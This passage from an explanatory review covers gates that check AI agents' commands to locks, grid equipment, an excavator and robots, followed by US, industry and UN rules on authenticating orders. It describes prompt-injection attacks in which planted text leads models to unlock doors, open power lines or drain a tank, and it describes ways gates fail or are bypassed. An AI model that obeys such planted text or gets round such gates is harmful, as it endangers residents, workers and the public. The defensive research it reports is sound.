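Zhan and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the gate's job, using six configurations of four openly available models in 9,510 trials altogether. The table gives average results from the main series, in which the models always gave their most likely answers.

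| What checked the request | Unauthorised requests that led to unlocking | Valid requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The door agent's model, with no rule | 87% | 1% |
| The same model, told to confirm that the resident is home | 91% | 4% |
| The same model, given the full policy in words | 25% | 17% |
| A second model that did nothing but check | 18% | 9% |
| SkillGuard | 0% | 0% |

When given the full policy in words, the models wrongly unlocked the door 183 times, and in 177 of those cases they had already looked up the records that should have stopped them. An unverified claim could also make them less likely to check. Given no rule, Mistral Small 24B stopped without acting in 58 of 60 trials when the message contained only the command, but unlocked the door in 53 of 60 when the message also claimed permission.

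One of the models' less serious errors was that they often accepted "Phone" where the policy said "phone", which a human guard would probably accept too. The attacker in this design can't write to the records, so the capital letter would more likely come from a software update than an attack, and rejecting it, as SkillGuard would, would lock out a resident who was really at home. The models also accepted a third of the presence readings that were one or two seconds too old. This is more serious, because a model that treats a time limit as approximate may also accept larger violations.

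Zhan and colleagues then wrote five policies for locks, a garage door, a siren and a camera. SkillGuard rejected all 682 requests that broke a rule and admitted all 150 valid ones, taking about a millisecond for each. They had not connected any real locks or sirens, so the requests went no further than the receiving agent's inbox.

Some agents rewrite their own instructions to work faster, and could remove a safety check that seemed to slow them down. SkillGuard therefore accepts an automatic change to a policy only if the change makes the policy stricter. To test this, the researchers asked the models 12 times for more convenient policies, such as one that accepted presence readings up to two minutes old. The models wrote a looser policy each time, and SkillGuard rejected all 12.

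Zhan and colleagues identify three cases in which an attack would still succeed. An attacker who takes over the main agent can issue real permissions. A thief with the resident's phone can stand near the door and create fresh evidence that the resident is home. Finally, SkillGuard cannot enforce a condition that the policy omits. When the researchers removed the two conditions about presence, SkillGuard admitted all 24 requests with missing or outdated evidence.

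### Testing a command on a model of the grid

An electricity company can't list every safe command in advance, because disconnecting a power line may be harmless at night but cause a blackout in the early evening. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) therefore calculates what each command would do before releasing it. The AI agent has no password or key for the grid equipment. It can only send proposals to a gate, and only the gate can pass commands on to the equipment.

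The attacker in Rafy's threat model can change the text the agent reads but cannot reach the equipment directly. For example, a tampered work order may tell the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear an error code. The resulting command has the right format, so a format check would allow it.

TwinGridShield applies the command to a computer model of the grid and calculates the new flow on every line. In a common simplification, the flow on a line is

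flow = b × (θ₁ − θ₂)

where b depends on the line, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the phase angles of the voltage at its two ends, which show how far one end's alternating voltage runs ahead of the other's. At every junction, the power that comes in has to equal the power that goes out, so the computer can solve for all the angles and flows together.

Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each carrying 60 megawatts and rated for 100. Opening one would push 120 megawatts through the other, so TwinGridShield blocks the command. It also blocks commands that would cut off part of the network, push a generator past its limits or disconnect too many customers. After blocking a command, it reports which limit the command would break and refers the decision to a person or a separately certified controller.

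Rafy tested the TwinGridShield gate on a standard test grid with 14 junctions and 20 lines. A simple program stood in for the AI agent and was set to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time in the simulated attacks. It proposed 421 unsafe commands in 500 trials. A format check let through all 421, a filter for suspicious text let through 210, and TwinGridShield let through none.

That zero is weak evidence about a real grid, because Rafy used the same calculation to decide which commands were unsafe and to block them. In simulations where customers' demand differed from the measurements by up to 20%, the gate accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. It accepted 30.09% when the lines could carry 20% less than the gate's data indicated, and about one in ten with a 5% error in the line ratings.

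Suppose the gate's limit for a line is set at its rating of 100 megawatts, but the line can carry only 80. The gate would then allow a command that puts 90 on the line. The company could set every limit 20% below the line's rating. That would block this command, but it would also block some useful commands on lines that can carry 100.

Rafy did not test a real language model, a series of commands or voltage limits. TwinGridShield also doesn't check whether anyone wanted the command. If planted text makes an agent needlessly open a lightly loaded line, the command passes because the grid can tolerate it. A system like AuthGuard-R would catch that command if the signed mission did not include the line.

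### Permission for one exact movement

An approval can also become outdated before the machine moves. An operator may approve an excavator's plan to empty its bucket at a certain site, then close the site because someone has walked into it. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tie each approval to one exact movement and keep checking it until the movement ends.

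After the language model proposes an action, trusted software calculates the full path of the excavator's joints. The gate checks the path and issues a single-use permission with an authentication tag that covers the action, the path, the machine's position, the current site rules and an expiry time. Just before the machine moves, the gate checks all of these again. It allows each joint to have drifted about six degrees, because a loaded machine never stands perfectly still. Once the machine starts moving, software checks every hundredth of a second whether the operator has withdrawn permission.

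The attacker may control what the model reads, which actions it proposes, and the content and timing of requests to move, but cannot send commands directly to the hydraulics. The gate permitted no unauthorised movement in 552 attack cases and allowed all 120 legitimate requests. A version that ran the full checks only at approval let 120 of the attacks through. Another version, which required the machine to be in exactly the approved position, refused 24 legitimate requests because of a 4-millimetre drift.

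The excavator is harder to stop than the other machines because it may be holding more than a tonne of soil. In simulations with loaded buckets, a gate that did not check during the movement let the machine drop up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil on the closed site. With continuous checks, the machine dropped nothing if the site closed before the bucket began to empty. If the bucket had already begun to empty, up to 0.33 cubic metres still fell.

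Freezing the machine at once reduced that to 0.24 cubic metres. But when the arm was swinging a full bucket, the sudden stop pushed the motor to its limit and made the arm swing back by about 25 degrees. The planned stop avoided this by letting the arm travel up to 33 degrees further, which could be dangerous if the person who had walked into the site was in its path.

All of this happened in simulation, and Heydari Shahna and colleagues paused the simulated machine while the software calculated how to stop it, typically for about 0.14 seconds. A real excavator would keep moving during that time.

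### What a fixed gate depends on

Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee holds only if the gate applies its rules correctly and every command passes through it. For machines, the gate's information about the world must also be true.

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives an example of a gate with false information. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second takes a quarter of a second to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin of 0.2 metres. A pallet blocks part of its view, and it can be sure of only 0.8 metres of clear floor. A gate with that information would refuse to let it continue. But a gate relying on an old map that shows an empty aisle would approve the movement, and nothing in the system would report an error. The paper, written by the head of a company called STATE16, proposes that the gate also check whether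 its information is recent and reliable enough for the action. In the example, it could refuse any movement based on a map older than a few seconds.

Engineers and technicians can create a path around the gate by accident. Engineers might set up a robot to carry out the model's commands directly if the gate's software crashes, to keep the robot working. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against this, because an attacker who could crash the gate would then control the robot. They suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or returning to a marked safe position. A technician can also create a path by giving the agent a maintenance password for one urgent repair and forgetting to revoke it.

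Even when all three conditions hold, an attacker can do harm with commands that the operator has permitted. Suppose an operator signs a mission allowing a model to open V-12 to any position up to 40% between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The tank holds 600 cubic metres, and with the valve at 40% it loses 75 cubic metres an hour more than the pumps replace. Planted text makes the model hold the valve at 40% from 8 a.m. The signature is valid and every command is within the mission's scope, but the tank is empty by 4 p.m.

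A rule that shuts V-12 when the tank falls to 200 cubic metres would stop the loss at 1:20 p.m. if the level sensor was right. The operator could also sign permission for only an hour at a time, so the model could drain no more than 75 cubic metres before she had a chance to notice the falling level. But she would have to sign ten times a day, and after a few weeks she might sign without looking at the tank.

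## Rules for AI in weapons and industrial control

The researchers who built gates for the hospital robot and the excavator did so by choice, but armed forces and utilities also have to consider what governments require or advise. The main American rules on AI in weapons require human judgment or control but do not expressly require a weapon to check who gave it an order. Most of what governments have published on AI in power stations and waterworks is advice that owners are free to ignore.

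### What the Pentagon requires of its weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, binds the whole department, including the armed forces. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human help once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force.

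The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles, so it does not cover a language model that passes a commander's orders to a group of camera drones, even if the commander later sends troops somewhere because of what the drones reported.

Designers must protect a weapon against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that could follow if "unauthorized parties" interfered with it. The original directive of 2012 referred to such parties gaining control of a weapon. Interference is broader, because it also covers someone who jams the link, sends a false position or plants text for a language model to read without taking control of the weapon.

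The department must also test each weapon against an enemy who adapts, and monitor whether later changes require new tests of its resistance to interference. Weapons that use AI must withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". The directive does not define spoofing, so a contractor could reasonably take the term to mean false sensor data and give less thought to false orders.

The directive has no clause specifically on authenticating orders and leaves the technical details to the department's general cybersecurity instruction. There is a good argument for omitting those details, since cryptographic methods change faster than policy and a public document should not describe how a particular weapon checks its orders. But the directive could have required a verified sender without naming a method, just as it requires other results, such as a weapon staying within a geographic area.

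Its definitions don't fill the gap. An operator is "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which would include someone operating a stolen weapon. The definition of an unintended engagement is more helpful. It covers force against anyone whom commanders or operators did not intend to attack. An attack prompted by a forged order would normally count, so designers have to reduce the risk of one.

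Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms can require a new review, but "substantial" is hard to define when the weapon contains a language model. In the DroneServer trials, Grok 4.20 followed a planted instruction only when its reasoning was switched off. A reviewer who treated that setting as minor would miss a large change in behaviour.

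### When the link fails or the operator wants to stop

The 2012 directive barred unmanned semi-autonomous weapons from choosing new targets by themselves after losing their communications link. The 2023 version has no such clause. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing the link would now count as autonomous and usually need the senior review, where officials could still reject it.

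Degraded communications now appear only in the directive's glossary, which lists them with jamming and spoofing as possible causes of failure. The department must reduce the probability and consequences of failures to an acceptable level. The glossary adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets", so a weapon does not have to hold fire whenever its link is in doubt. Nuclear locks raise the same problem, because they must always allow authorized use and never allow unauthorized use.

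The limits that a commander sets beforehand therefore mainly determine what a weapon may do after losing its link. Suppose that an armed drone is allowed to attack missile launchers inside a 10-kilometre square until 14:30, and that jamming cuts its link at 14:10. The directive would let it keep searching for 20 minutes. If it cannot finish the attack within the limits, it has to stop or ask the operator, and without a link it can only stop.

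The limits need protection too. If an enemy could send the drone a forged message that moved the square over a friendly position, the drone would attack friendly forces while staying within its new limits.

The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have an operator who can call off an attack in progress. Weapons that do are classed as operator-supervised, and some of them, such as guns that defend a base against incoming missiles, are exempt from the senior review. All weapons need clear procedures for switching their functions on and off, and the Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate an AI system that behaves in an unintended way. A missile that has flown out of radio range may still meet the requirement for on-off procedures, because its crew could have switched it off before launch.

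An order to stop a weapon needs authentication more than a railway's emergency stop does, because a forged order could switch off a base's defences during an attack. In 30 seconds without defences, a missile flying at 250 metres a second would cover 7.5 kilometres.

Scharre (2023), who studies autonomous weapons at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out a requirement new in 2023 that the relevant staff be able to understand and audit the technology and its data sources. After an attack on the wrong target, audit records could help investigators tell a forged order from a mistake by the AI, if they include the orders the weapon received and the result of any check on those orders.

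### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It defines the chain of command as a properly designated succession of individuals who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective.

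An AI system can respect such a chain only if it can distinguish orders given by people in the chain from orders given by anyone else. The memorandum does not explain how. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, and an intruder with a stolen account would also have that ability.

The memorandum is more specific about suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A contract can stop a supplier from doing this deliberately, but it won't stop an intruder who takes over the supplier's update system, as happened with the network that managed Viasat's modems. To keep such an intruder out, the military's computers would have to reject any update not signed by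 both the government and the supplier.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite. Gallego asked how the department would limit the danger if the new version shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to use their judgment. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the update was still pending in late July.

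Shorter testing would matter for the command channel, because the 2023 directive relies heavily on tests to show that a weapon resists interference. The directive also relies on a separate Pentagon programme for responsible AI for its definition of robust AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of that programme's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The duty to build robust AI is binding, but the office that should help contractors meet it has had too few staff to finish the work.

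In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe return to manual control. The military would also have to keep records of how a weapon selected its targets. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft as largely endorsing the Pentagon's use of lethal autonomous weapons. The office that would test these weapons faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

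The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. A president could therefore still base a decision on targets that an AI system had chosen, and every launch code would be valid even if an enemy had tampered with the data the system used.

### An Army memo on who could see and do what

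In 2025 the American army found that a new command system lacked basic controls. The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), is a network that links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build a prototype, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. Anduril said it had the system working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract.

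In September 2025, the office of the Army's chief technology officer assessed the prototype in an internal memo. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk* (Stone, 2025) reports that the memo found "fundamental security" problems and recommended treating the system as a very high risk. It quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing." The memo's author also could not verify that the software was secure.

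In terms of the valve example, the network might identify a user as a laboratory technician but still show her everything the shift supervisor could see. If her account then did something harmful, there would be no record of it. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a summary of the press coverage, reports that any authorised user had unrestricted access to data and that several outside companies' applications had serious flaws.

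The published passages concern access to information and do not show that a user could have sent a false order to a unit. But an enemy who can read every report on the network knows what a believable order would look like. Colombian army intelligence learned this about FARC's orders by listening to its radio traffic.

Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version of the programme. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. According to Particle.news, the Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said staff had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

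These replies are compatible with the memo. A prototype often lacks controls that its builders add later, and the Army's own assessor found the gaps. Palantir's reply covers the least, because a platform can be sound even if the larger system gives every user too much access. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Army moved beyond the prototype and chose Anduril, with Palantir, to provide the system's common data layer. The timing of the repairs matters almost as much as making them, because access controls and logs become harder to add as more units and applications join.

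### Advice to power and water companies

In December 2025, CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants. A model can invent facts, and its answers are hard to predict or explain.

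The agencies have fewer objections to AI that advises people. A model might detect unusual vibration in a pump and suggest an inspection. For actions with serious consequences, the agencies want a person to decide, and they hold the plant's staff responsible for safety whatever the AI recommends. They also want owners to plan for the AI's failure, so that staff can bypass it and run the equipment by conventional automation or by hand. Staff who rarely work without the AI may forget how, so they have to practise.

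At the water company, a model could recommend opening V-12 to 20% and an operator could approve it, and the controller would still enforce its fixed limit of 40%. The operator's approval reaches the controller as a message. If the controller does not authenticate that message, an intruder can forge it without involving the model. CISA's study of industrial protocols, published two months later, examines the link between operator and controller and why so many owners leave it unprotected.

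The guidance is voluntary, so it does not bar an owner from letting a language model control a safety valve. After an accident, though, a regulator or court might ask why the company had ignored the guidance.

### Identity for AI agents

NIST is examining how a computer should identify an AI agent and establish what it may do, a question closer to the command channel. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project to apply existing login and permission standards to agents in companies. The centre asked for comments on how an agent should prove that it acts for a particular person, how to keep records, and how to limit the damage from prompt injection.

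Many companies let an AI agent use an employee's account. If the agent opens valve V-12 through the shift supervisor's account, the action is logged under her name. If the agent had its own identity and a permission delegated by the supervisor, the log would include both names, and the company could withdraw the agent's access without locking her out.

This would help with the confused deputy problem, because a breaker could reject a command from an agent whose permission came from someone entitled only to read alarms. This would not catch a planted instruction that stays within the agent's permission. The concept paper created no duties, and it mainly covered office software, where a wrong action is often easier to reverse than the opening of a breaker.

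### Whose order counts as human control

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Neither commitment is a treaty, but the 2026 one is weaker because it has no agreed wording.

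On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva decided to begin drafting rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write the rules, and governments have not yet decided whether they will be binding.

| Text | Force | What it contains on control and orders |
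|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Binds the US Department of Defense | Human judgment and protection against interference, but no separate rule on authenticating orders |
| NSPM-11 | Binds US national security agencies | Respect for the chain of command, with no method for recognising it |
| Senate draft | A proposal | Human supervision, intervention and manual control |
| AI guidance for industrial plants | Advice | Human decisions on safety and a way to run the plant without AI |
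| NIST concept paper | A proposal for a project | How to identify an agent and the person it acts for |
| US–China statements | Political promises | Human control of nuclear weapons, and reportedly human involvement in military decisions |
| UN decision | A mandate to draft rules | No agreed rules yet |

"Human control" depends on the machine being able to identify who gave an order. A weapon that obeys an enemy's forged order to fire is still under human control, because the enemy is human. The NIST paper comes closest to addressing this problem, although it was not written for weapons.

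Policy debates have mostly been about how much human supervision to require. An article in War on the Rocks notes that Directive 3000.09 prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. It objects to the phrase human "in the loop" because that implies constant supervision, which even many conventional weapons lack, and instead emphasises the person who authorises force before a weapon is deployed. If human control lies in that authorisation, it should get the strictest check, because it may be impossible to correct a forged one after launch.

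The experts drafting the UN rules could require that a weapon verify who activated it and who set or changed its limits, and keep a record of both. Other governments would struggle to confirm that a country complied, since no army is likely to let a rival inspect how its weapons authenticate commanders. But each army has its own reasons to comply, because a weapon that accepts forged orders may first be used against the soldiers who launched it.
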